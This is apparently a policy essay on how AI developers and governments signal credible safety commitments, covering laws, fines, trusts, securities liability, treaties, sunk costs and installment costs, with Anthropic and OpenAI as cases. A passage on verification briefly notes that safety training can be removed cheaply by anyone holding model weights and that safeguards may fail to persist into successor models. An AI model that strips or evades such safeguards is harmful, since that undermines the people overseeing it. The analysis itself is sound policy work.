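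California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act that March, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives its effective date as January 1, 2027. Both laws are politically vulnerable. The National Law Review notes that President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation days before New York first enacted its law. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress could override one, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it.

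### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories write a safety and security framework, give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy, and proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable under their own criteria. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, combines sample wording with placeholders for the developer to fill in.

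Signatories can revise their frameworks if they record what they changed and why. Unlike in California, the duty to reduce risk comes from the Act itself, so a developer that weakened its framework too far could break the law even while following that framework. Developers that refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did, still have that duty.

The Act allowed the European Commission to enforce these duties from August 2, 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which might cost far more than the fine.

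### What the fines are worth

Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as reported by Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. At that rate, the maximum fines compare with its revenue as follows:

| Law | Maximum fine | Equivalent in Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 8 minutes, then 23 minutes |
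| EU AI Act | 3% of annual turnover, about $2 billion | 11 days |

A developer would gain less from a breach than its revenue suggests, because it would earn most of that revenue anyway. Suppose it makes an extra $400 million in profit by skipping a promised safeguard and releasing a model 90 days early. A $1 million fine would hardly deter it. Neither state law specifies how to count a continuing breach, but even if a court treated each day as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be $90 million in California and $268 million in New York. The European fine could deter the developer if it saw more than a one-in-five chance of paying the full amount.

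Both states had considered larger fines, but these would still have been small for Anthropic, which takes in $10 million in revenue every 78 minutes. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that legislators cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes a similar cut in New York, from $10 million and $30 million to the present figures.

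The state laws may work better by strengthening other penalties. A developer accused of breaking a voluntary pledge can argue about the wording indefinitely, but a court ruling would give customers and legislators a clear finding. Legal liability also gives developers a reason to promise less, however. They could be sued for continuing past a threshold at which they had promised to pause, but would risk very little by promising only to "consider appropriate measures".

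Outside review could limit this problem. Under *The Frontier Act*, a federal bill from the Office of Representative Trahan, licensed independent bodies would assess whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate. A developer could still choose its own wording, but it would no longer be the only judge of whether that wording was adequate.

### Charters and trusts

A company can also try to bind its future leaders through its own structure. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The cap lowered the gain from breaking a promise instead of raising the penalty, as a fine would. It was far too high to affect ordinary business decisions, but it would have mattered if AI made the company extraordinarily rich. A fixed penalty would be least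 effective in that situation.

The cap lasted six years. In October 2025, OpenAI turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary, uncapped shares. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained conditions, including a requirement that directors consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security questions. Those conditions give outsiders some power over the company, but the removal of the cap shows that a company can drop a financial limit before it restricts any returns.

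Formal control can also fail when a board uses it. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. In a 2024 open letter quoted by the California State Assembly, current and former OpenAI employees doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome AI companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight.

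Anthropic ties its hands mainly through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect and can remove a majority of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its application to sell shares to the public. This arrangement should make the board less likely to abandon a costly promise under pressure from investors, although the Trust does not control the directors' individual decisions.

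In October 2026, directors chosen by the Trust did not hold a majority on Anthropic's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists seven seats, four of them filled by the Trust, but one of those four was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive able to break a tie. The agreement governing the Trust isn't public, so outsiders can't check what it would take to dissolve it.

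The planned share sale would also give Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, though not on the Trust's directors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the original filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust, and that the Trust would run the company only once enough founders had left. On that reading, the structure protects Anthropic's promises from outside shareholders and perhaps from the founders' successors, but does much less to restrain the founders if they change their minds.

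Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. This duty leaves them a lot of discretion. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it, and those shareholders may have profited from the breach.

### Promises to investors

Selling shares to the public creates another possible penalty. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company if its registration statement contains a materially false statement or a misleading omission, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. This liability begins when the registration takes effect. Damages can reach the price investors paid for their shares, so a large offering could expose a company to billions of dollars in claims.

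This rule can cover a safety statement that matters to investors, including one in a filing such as Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), submitted on November 10. Karnofsky described strong pressure at Anthropic to find that its models were below a threshold. Securities liability pushes the other way, because investors could sue if the company played down a material risk.

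But it doesn't require the company to be careful. A developer can tell investors it will race ahead, and then do so, without misleading them. Its lawyers' safest course is to disclose many risks and promise little. In Mowshowitz's reading, the original filing makes clear that Anthropic won't slow down on its own, and it plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety.

The penalty also depends on investors losing money. If a company's share price rises when it breaks a safety promise, its shareholders have no loss to recover, even when the breach harms other people.

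### Why governments avoid binding themselves

Reiter argues that governments rarely bind themselves by treaty to fight. A leader whose hands are tied may have to join a war that the country would have been better off avoiding. If nuclear weapons are involved, that mistake could destroy the country, so leaders accept less credibility to keep the option of staying out. They prefer to sink costs, which can show commitment without removing that option.

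Reiter finds that every alliance treaty since 1945, even those in which the United States promises to defend dozens of countries, contains language that lets its members stay out of a war without clearly violating the text. He also finds no clear violations in that period. Because the treaties are hard to clearly violate, this record is weak evidence that they tied anyone's hands, just as a developer's compliance with a framework it can rewrite is weak evidence of restraint. Reiter thinks alliances deter attackers mainly by helping members coordinate their forces in peacetime.

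He limits the argument to commitments to go to war. In other areas, he expects governments to weigh credibility against flexibility and sometimes choose credibility. A state should usually find a promise of restraint easier to accept, because keeping it in the wrong circumstances means losing some advantage, whereas keeping a promise to fight could mean nuclear war. A state can often leave an arms control treaty before the treaty harms it, as the United States did when it withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after six months' notice. Nearly every government has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapons and allows international inspections.

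AI could make governments much more afraid of restraint. A government that believed AI could give a decisive strategic advantage would worry that a rival might gain one by cheating while the government kept its own promise. Six months' notice would offer little reassurance if a rival could win the race in three months. Reiter's argument therefore applies best to promises about the most powerful AI, where rivals most need reassurance, and less well to narrow promises that would do a state little harm if a rival broke them.

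Domestic law can also bind a government, but exceptions can weaken the commitment. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could require the president to consult Congress before a first strike, an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. They warn that existing proposals might not cover an attack by AI. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. An automated attack might involve no soldiers and finish in a day. Presidents can also delay telling the full congressional intelligence committees about covert action, so Congress might learn of an attack too late to object.

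### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

In November 2026, governments meeting at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. UN talks on these weapons had begun in 2014. The governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding, and both the United States and Russia had resisted binding rules.

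Agreeing to draft a text reveals little about a government's intentions, because a government can agree whether it plans to accept strict limits, weaken them or refuse to sign. The decision fits Reiter's broader point that states keep their options open, although a disagreement over what the rules should cover could also have led to it.

A binding treaty wouldn't be enough to tie a government's hands, because other states would still have to detect a breach. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs a human operator may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the need for the operator. Governments might reasonably hesitate to give up a weapon when they can't tell whether their rivals have done so. Vague definitions could also leave a binding rule no stronger than a pledge.

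### Removing the option to break the promise

Under the devices above, the sender can still break its promise if it accepts the consequences. Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure guarantees, which would make the forbidden action very difficult or impossible. One kind would remove dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design new superweapons, from a country's AI systems. Another would leave the capabilities in place but make the systems refuse to use them, even if their own government ordered it.

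A guarantee of this kind would remove the need to find a large enough penalty, because the size of the gain no longer matters if the government can't exploit its lead. A later, more aggressive government would face the same limit.

Another idea is "active shields", weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. These would have to make up most of a country's arsenal, or the country could attack with the rest. They would also need to resist deception, since their owner might fake an attack to unlock them and an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. A geographic limit would be simpler, because a missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace would need to detect only its own location, not who started the war.

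A less absolute option is automatic degradation, in which evidence of a first strike would shut down some of the attacker's own assets, such as its military data centers. This is a form of tying hands because the attacker can still choose to strike, but the penalty follows without anyone deciding to impose it. Patell and Guest point to the "snapback" clause in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a party reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned the next month. Russia and China refused to recognize them, so enforcing the automatic penalty still depended on governments.

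Governments may not want machines to make these decisions. Reiter finds that no state has given a computer the power to start a war, even though doing so might make its threats more credible. An active shield would prevent an attack rather than launch one as a doomsday machine would, but a fault in the shield could still leave a country defenseless.

### Verification and successor systems

A foreclosure guarantee reassures a rival only if the rival can confirm that it exists. In the earlier example, the rival attacks if it sees more than a 15% chance of exploitation. If the rival is certain that the sender would exploit any lead it could, it will refrain from attacking only if it is at least 85% confident that the guarantee will hold.

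To be that confident, the rival would have to check that every AI system it knows about has the promised limits, and that no secret system lacks them. The first check is difficult because the sender won't want to reveal how its best models work. Anyone with access to a model's weights can also undo common forms of safety training cheaply, so one inspection wouldn't be enough. The second check might require the rival to track most of the sender's computing power, including any in hidden data centers.

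The technology for the first check is immature. Researchers have proposed building controls into AI chips to enforce limits on what a model can do, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that these could take several years to develop. Even then, limits on the models might not be enough. A system that refuses to design weapons could still make discoveries in chemistry or engineering that people then use to build them. Blocking all such work would remove much of the system's value.

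The guarantee could fail with each new generation of AI, particularly when current systems help build their successors. If the rival thinks each generation has a 95% chance of preserving the limits, its confidence that they still hold falls to about 86% after three generations and 81% after four, which is low enough for it to attack.

Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to help build a successor without the guarantee. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI system's behavior persist that reliably. A method that did could also lock in mistaken or malicious principles, and it would conflict with the common safety aim of letting people correct an AI system's goals when they turn out to be wrong.

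## Sinking costs: money and opportunities given up at once

A developer or a government can try to show that it is sincere by giving something up at once, whereas laws, trusts and treaties are meant to change what happens to a sender that breaks its word. It might turn down a contract, hold back a product that customers would have bought, or spend money on something that has no other use. A state that dismantles a working weapons laboratory loses both the building and whatever the scientists in it would have produced.

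A delayed sale is a sunk cost only if the customer never comes back. If a developer holds back a model for two months and its customers wait, most of the revenue arrives later.

### The net-cost test

A sender usually gives up less than the announced cost of a sacrifice. Its net cost is the cost beyond what it would have borne anyway, minus whatever it gets back in other ways. The sacrifice is informative if a sincere sender would gain more than its net cost from being believed, and an insincere sender would gain less.

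Suppose a developer starts a $100 million safety program to persuade a government not to pass a strict law. The program also yields $70 million, because the tests improve its product and the publicity attracts customers. (Avoiding the law isn't part of the $70 million, since that is what the developer wants the signal to achieve.) An insincere developer therefore has a net cost of $30 million. If a sincere developer would pay $20 million just to have safer models, its net cost is only $10 million:

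| $ million | Sincere developer | Insincere developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the program | 100 | 100 |
| Product quality and publicity | −70 | −70 |
| Value it places on safety itself | −20 | 0 |
| Net cost | 10 | 30 |

If avoiding the law is worth $20 million to each developer, only the sincere one runs the program, and the government can rely on the signal. If it is worth $50 million to each, both run the program and the government learns nothing. The signal also fails if avoiding the law is worth $20 million to the sincere developer but $40 million to the insincere one. This is quite likely, because the insincere developer would have to change its behavior more to comply. For the same reason, sunk costs could not separate the two types of state in Patell and Guest's model.

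An existing law might already require $40 million of the program, though the press release would still give the full $100 million. Only the other $60 million would then be a sacrifice, and only the benefits from that part would offset it. If those benefits come to $45 million, the insincere developer's net cost falls to $15 million, and it would run the program to gain $20 million.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what the signal stands for. The insincere developer here isn't faking the signal in that sense, because it does run the program. An auditor could confirm all of the spending without learning the developer's reasons for it.

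### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, which it was not going to sell to the public. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic had concluded the model was too capable at cyberattacks for a broad release. Instead, Anthropic offered it to selected partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They could then find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

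Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the web page for this scheme, promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The donations are a clear sunk cost, but a small one. Particle News reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the start of June, and at the later rate the company took in $4 million every 45 minutes. The credits are worth $100 million only at Anthropic's own prices, which were $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) the model reads and $125 per million it writes. The computing power behind them presumably cost Anthropic less. The credits also served as free samples for some of the world's largest software buyers.

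The bigger sacrifice was revenue from everyone who couldn't buy the model. Anthropic gave no figure, and any estimate depends on guesses. The restriction on this class of model lasted nine weeks, though Amodei later spoke of a four-month delay, which presumably includes time before the announcement. If a general release would have raised annual revenue of $30 billion by a tenth, the nine-week wait cost about $500 million in sales.

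The true figure could also be close to zero. Some customers would have bought Anthropic's older models in the meantime, and Particle News reported that demand was straining the company's supply of computing power. A company that can't serve all its customers loses little by withholding one model, because it can use the same chips to sell access to another.

Anthropic also had selfish reasons to wait. If attackers had used its model to break into hospitals or banks, it would have faced lawsuits and probably new laws. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes safety as central to the company's brand, so visible caution probably helps it win customers. An insincere developer in Anthropic's position might well have made the same choice. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that OpenAI similarly gave unrestricted access to its most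 cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers and partners. If developers with different attitudes to risk all restrict such models, outsiders can learn little about any one of them from the restriction.

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public at twice the price of its Opus models. Fable 5 passes risky requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model. Anthropic released the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5, to a small group of vetted users.

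None of this broke a promise. In April, Anthropic said that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally but eventually wanted its users to deploy "Mythos-class models at scale", in a statement quoted by WaveSpeed, an AI vendor. Preview was still available only to partners by September, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. But the quick release of Fable 5 shows that Anthropic had given up only a few weeks of sales, not the market for its best models. The decision to withhold Preview is reasonable evidence that Anthropic will accept a short delay to build safeguards against a danger it can demonstrate, but much weaker evidence that it would accept a long pause over a danger still in doubt.

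Later in June, the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports. The department later lifted the restrictions. The shutdown may have cost Anthropic more than the credits and donations together, but it is not evidence of the company's intentions, since any developer would have had to comply.

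### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's refusal to loosen its limits on military use is a better test, because rivals faced a similar demand and answered differently. In July 2025 the company signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, with terms that barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a court opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused on February 26. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days.

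The label also cost Anthropic business with other companies. MeriTalk reported in April that defense contractors could no longer use Claude for Pentagon work but could still use it elsewhere. By mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, according to Fortune (2026).

#### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin first suspended the government's measures and then, on August 27, ruled them unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after labeling it a danger, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026).

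The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the second law, upholding the Pentagon's decision on September 25 by two votes to one. It found "ample support" for the claim that Claude posed a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

If Anthropic wins, it may recover some of the business it lost. The refusal would still be just as informative as a signal, because the company couldn't count on winning when it refused in February.

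#### What the refusal reveals

Giving up the contract was a modest sacrifice. Even if the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million within a year, it would have been about 1.4% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in February. Retaliation was a more serious danger, and Anthropic knew about it in advance. *Comprehension Decay Went Live This Week*, a forum post from that week, cites a Bloomberg report that Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to comply. Only the losses that Anthropic expected when it refused count as evidence of its sincerity. It may not have foreseen the supply-chain label, which the government had typically reserved for foreign adversaries.

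Customers and investors did not desert the company. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled between February and June, and that in May it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. The refusal may have attracted some customers who disliked the Pentagon's demands, which would lower its net cost. But the growth could just as easily have come from better models, and sales might have grown faster without the dispute. Anthropic's share prospectus warns that customers may delay or abandon purchases because of the dispute, but lawyers write such warnings to cover every possibility, so this one doesn't show that customers left.

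Rivals' behavior is more informative than any of these figures. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's demands, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. So Anthropic accepted losses that two competitors chose to avoid, whereas its caution over Mythos Preview resembled what OpenAI was already doing. This doesn't prove that the rivals cared less about surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued that existing laws and military policies already covered Anthropic's concerns, and a company that believed this could have signed in good conscience.

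A sacrifice that persuades some audiences that a company keeps to its principles can persuade others that it is an unreliable supplier. The Pentagon drew the second conclusion from Anthropic's refusal. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

The refusal is evidence that Anthropic was unusually willing to lose business over these two military uses, but not that it would bear heavy losses for every safety commitment. On February 24, the day Hegseth issued his ultimatum, Anthropic published the policy that dropped its promise to pause.

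Only part of the cost is sunk. Anthropic can't recover the months of Pentagon business it has already lost, but it might be able to end its exclusion by accepting the terms. That possibility gives it a continuing reason to give in, which a purely sunk cost would not. Each month it holds out adds a little to the evidence from February.

### Who pays for licenses and test facilities

CSET counts licensing rules and test facilities as sunk costs, but its general definition of a costly signal, one whose sender loses something by backing down, is closer to tying hands.

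Developers bear most of the expense of a licensing law, so the government's own cost is mainly political. The law angers an industry and may slow the country's companies in competition with foreign ones. A government that accepts this cost may well take the dangers of AI seriously. But a government that doesn't might pass the same law to protect its biggest companies, since a license that costs $5 million is trivial for the largest developers and ruinous for a small one. Foreign observers would learn more from seeing whether the regulator ever refuses a license to one of those companies.

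A developer that buys a compulsory license reveals almost nothing, because every developer that wants to stay in business has to buy one. Under the net-cost test, the license is an expense it would have had anyway. A developer would make a real sacrifice if it submitted to the license's checks a year before the law required them, provided that the early license didn't also help it win customers.

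Test facilities raise a different problem because they are useful even to a government with aggressive plans. A range where engineers check that a military drone hits only its intended targets also helps them build a better weapon. Only spending that serves no other purpose is informative about a government's intentions. For instance, a government might build a secure site where inspectors from rival states could examine its AI systems without copying them. The site would be of little use to a government that never meant to let the inspectors in.

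If taxpayers fund a testing laboratory and developers use it for free, the laboratory may be some evidence of the government's priorities but is little evidence of the developers' priorities. The developers give up only some staff time and get free test results in return.

### Rich senders and later decisions

A sum that would prove a small company's sincerity may be too small to prove a large one's. Mowshowitz calculates from Anthropic's share filing that the company had $131 billion on hand, so spending $100 million would use up less than a thousandth of it. A start-up with $150 million would have to spend two-thirds of its money to spend the same amount. If a government trusted only developers that spent $100 million to show their sincerity, it would end up trusting rich developers and wrongly suspecting sincere ones that couldn't afford it.

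The government could ask for a share of each developer's wealth instead. This would be fairer to start-ups, but it wouldn't separate a sincere rich developer from an insincere one, since both would owe the same amount.

A past sacrifice also does not restrain later decisions. Anthropic had already given money to open-source groups when it decided whether Fable 5 was safe to release, and neither choice would have recovered that money.

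Patell and Guest suggest that a past sacrifice might still matter because audiences may be angrier at a sender that wastes resources on a promise and then breaks it than at one that merely breaks it. If Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms now, its staff could ask why it had put them through months of litigation and lost contracts. The earlier loss would have raised the penalty for giving in, which helps tie the company's hands. But this extra penalty would protect only the two limits that Anthropic fought over, and only for as long as its staff and customers remembered the fight.

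## Installment costs: promises paid for over time

A developer that announces a safety budget for the next five years has not yet shown what it is willing to lose, as it would have by turning down a contract last year. The installments are due later, and the developer owes them whether or not it keeps its word. The government therefore has to predict whether the developer will pay and how much of a burden the payments will be.

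### Payments the sender can and cannot escape

Some installments can't be avoided. Quek's example is a state that has built something it can't dismantle quickly, or that would cost more to dismantle than to maintain. Closing a nuclear base abroad is also expensive, because bringing the weapons and staff home may cost nearly as much as sending them did. A developer would be in a similar position if it signed a ten-year lease on a secure laboratory with no exit clause.

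The sender can usually stop the installments. A legislature can cut a budget, and a chief executive can move staff to other work. The sender may therefore need to back such installments with a commitment that ties its hands.

The insincere sender is also more likely to stop paying. Suppose a developer backs its promise with five yearly payments of 10. A sincere developer intends to pay all 50, while an insincere one pays the first 10 and cancels the rest once the government has dropped the strict law it was considering. The same announcement then costs the sincere developer five times as much, whereas Spence's condition requires it to cost the sincere developer less.

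An exit fee would keep the developer paying if it were at least as large as the payments the developer would save by stopping. For five payments of 10, ignoring interest, the fee would have to be at least 40 after the first payment, 30 after the second and so on down to 10. Someone outside the company must also be able to collect it. A developer can tie its hands in this way by signing a five-year contract to fund a university laboratory, but not by announcing an internal budget.

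Even an exit fee that always kept a signaler paying would only make the installments as certain as a sunk cost. If sincere and insincere signalers face the same cost, observers can't use it to tell them apart when the insincere one has more to gain from being believed, as Patell and Guest found for promises of restraint.

### The time discount and the commitment discount

Quek argues that receivers should mark down an installment cost twice. The time discount applies because a cost due later weighs less on the sender than the same cost today, and the commitment discount reflects the chance that the sender won't pay.

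Suppose a sender promises *n* yearly payments of *c*, starting a year from now. Let δ be the weight today of a cost of 1 due in a year. Let *q* be the chance that the sender makes each payment, provided it has made all the earlier ones. The promise is then worth

*c* × [δ*q* + (δ*q*)<sup>2</sup> + … + (δ*q*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

For five payments of 10, this gives:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
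|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On paper | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Time discount (δ = 0.9) | 9.0 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 5.9 | 36.9 |
| Both discounts (δ = 0.9, *q* = 0.8) | 7.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 20.7 |

In the last row, even the first payment is uncertain. If the sender puts that payment in escrow, only the other four are uncertain, and the total rises to 25.9. With both discounts applied in full, a sender would have to promise about 24 a year to match a sunk cost of 50.

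The sender can do little about the time discount except pay sooner, but it can shrink the commitment discount by tying its hands. For example, an exit fee that raised *q* from 0.8 to 0.95 would increase the total from 20.7 to 32.0.

People may not discount future costs at a steady rate. Quek cites research on hyperbolic discounting, in which the perceived size of a cost falls quickly over short delays and slowly over long ones. Under one common formula, 1/(1 + 0.5*t*) for a delay of *t* years, moving a payment from today to next year cuts its perceived size by a third, but moving it from year ten to year eleven cuts it by only about 8%. A program whose first payment is immediate may therefore look much stronger than one that starts next year.

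Other research suggests that people think about the distant future abstractly and optimistically. A government with a ten-year plan may overestimate how convincing the plan is, and its rival may grow more confident in whatever it already believed. Quek's survey found only weak evidence that installment costs persuade anyone, and it can't separate these effects because it gave participants no payment schedule.

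### When the receiver doesn't know how patient the sender is

The formula depends on δ, which the receiver may not know. Quek points to a 2019 model by the political scientist Kyle Haynes in which a receiver's uncertainty about the sender's time horizon affects whether reassurance is credible and whether the two can cooperate.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose an insincere government would gain 20 from being believed but would then have to make five payments of 10. If its δ is 0.9, the payments have a present value of 36.9, so it doesn't make the promise. If its δ is 0.5, their present value is only 9.7, so it does. A rival that doesn't know how patient the government is can't tell whether the promise would have deterred an insincere one.

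Politicians often have short time horizons. A government that expects to lose the next election can announce a ten-year program and leave most of the cost to its successor.

Installments are a poor test of an impatient sender. A few years of good behavior are also a poor test of a patient one, because patience makes it easier for a hostile state to behave well until it has the lead.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

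In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the new team. Product teams compete for the same chips, so the promise looked more expensive than most donations.

Sutskever and Leike resigned ten months later, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike's public complaint is consistent with their account, though anonymous sources may have grievances. OpenAI moved the research to other teams, so some of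 the spending may have continued there.

The promise had no schedule. According to Fortune, it was unclear whether OpenAI meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. With the discounts used above, 10 units of computing power are worth 4.7 if spread evenly over four years and 2.7 if all delivered in the fourth. Without a schedule, nobody could show in May 2024 that OpenAI had missed an installment.

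The promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so it became easier to keep as the company grew, which makes the reported shortfall worse. If OpenAI's computing power increased tenfold, for example, the promised amount would be 2% of the total. OpenAI had made no contract that an outsider could enforce, and the penalty was bad press and the loss of some researchers.

### CSET's case: holding back the first Claude

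Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. CSET's case study of language models argues that ChatGPT set off "frantic corner-cutting" among competitors. By waiting until another company had a similar product, Anthropic gave up future revenue, and the study counts this loss as an installment cost that made the company's commitment to safety more credible.

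The label is debatable, because this cost depended on what Anthropic did next. The company gave up revenue from Claude only while it held the model back, and it could have ended the loss at any time by releasing it. By March 2023 the delay was over and its cost was sunk.

CSET's reading has some merit, however. ChatGPT won an enormous number of users before Claude was on sale, so part of the cost of Anthropic's late start would have fallen in the future whatever the company did next.

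It is harder to see who received the signal. Anthropic hadn't publicly promised to wait, and few people outside the company knew in 2022 that it had a model to release. It didn't explain the decision until March 2023. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and tested it for months before releasing it, also in March 2023, so a delay of several months didn't set Anthropic apart. CSET's study suggests that the earlier launch of ChatGPT overshadowed OpenAI's detailed public account of GPT-4's risks.

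### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced a set of measures that Anthropic had taken or would take on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, describe three that cost the company time:

- Anthropic moved pretraining of its next models, the stage in which they learn from huge amounts of text, from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks, and the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security.
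- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.
- Anthropic has stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

The company is also moving more than 100 people to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the earlier transfers were indefinite and that those now moving include several senior leaders.

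As with the first Claude, most of the cost comes from restraint. Each week of restraint becomes a sunk cost once it passes, and the weeks still to come are installments that Anthropic can cancel.

#### What the training delay costs

The essay, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), calls the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. He thinks his model makes this estimate slightly too low.

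Six weeks is how much later one training run starts, while Lifland's estimate is how much later AI becomes dangerous, given that Anthropic's other research continues. The company can presumably start the run in January with better methods than it had in November, and so recover most of the lost time.

How strongly the delay shows Anthropic's sincerity depends on how much the company loses by it, and neither figure measures that loss. Six weeks without a new product could greatly reduce sales even if the underlying research hardly slows. But a company that expects to catch up almost completely gives up little of its competitive position.

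Anthropic's shares rose by 7–8% on the morning of the news, though they had fallen below their initial price the week before, and it's impossible to tell from one morning's trading why they rose. If investors welcomed the delay, perhaps because it made an accident or a harsh law less likely, its net cost to the company was even smaller.

#### What the 14-day wait costs

The waiting period looks more like a true series of installments, because each frontier model requires a new wait. Lifland considers it the more useful measure. He predicts that if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found a delay of 37 days before superintelligence.

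Adding up the waits gives a larger number. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, gets 84 days by supposing that six more generations of Claude will bring AI beyond human control. He also generously assumes that no progress happens while the company waits. But Gould and Bostock point out that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker.

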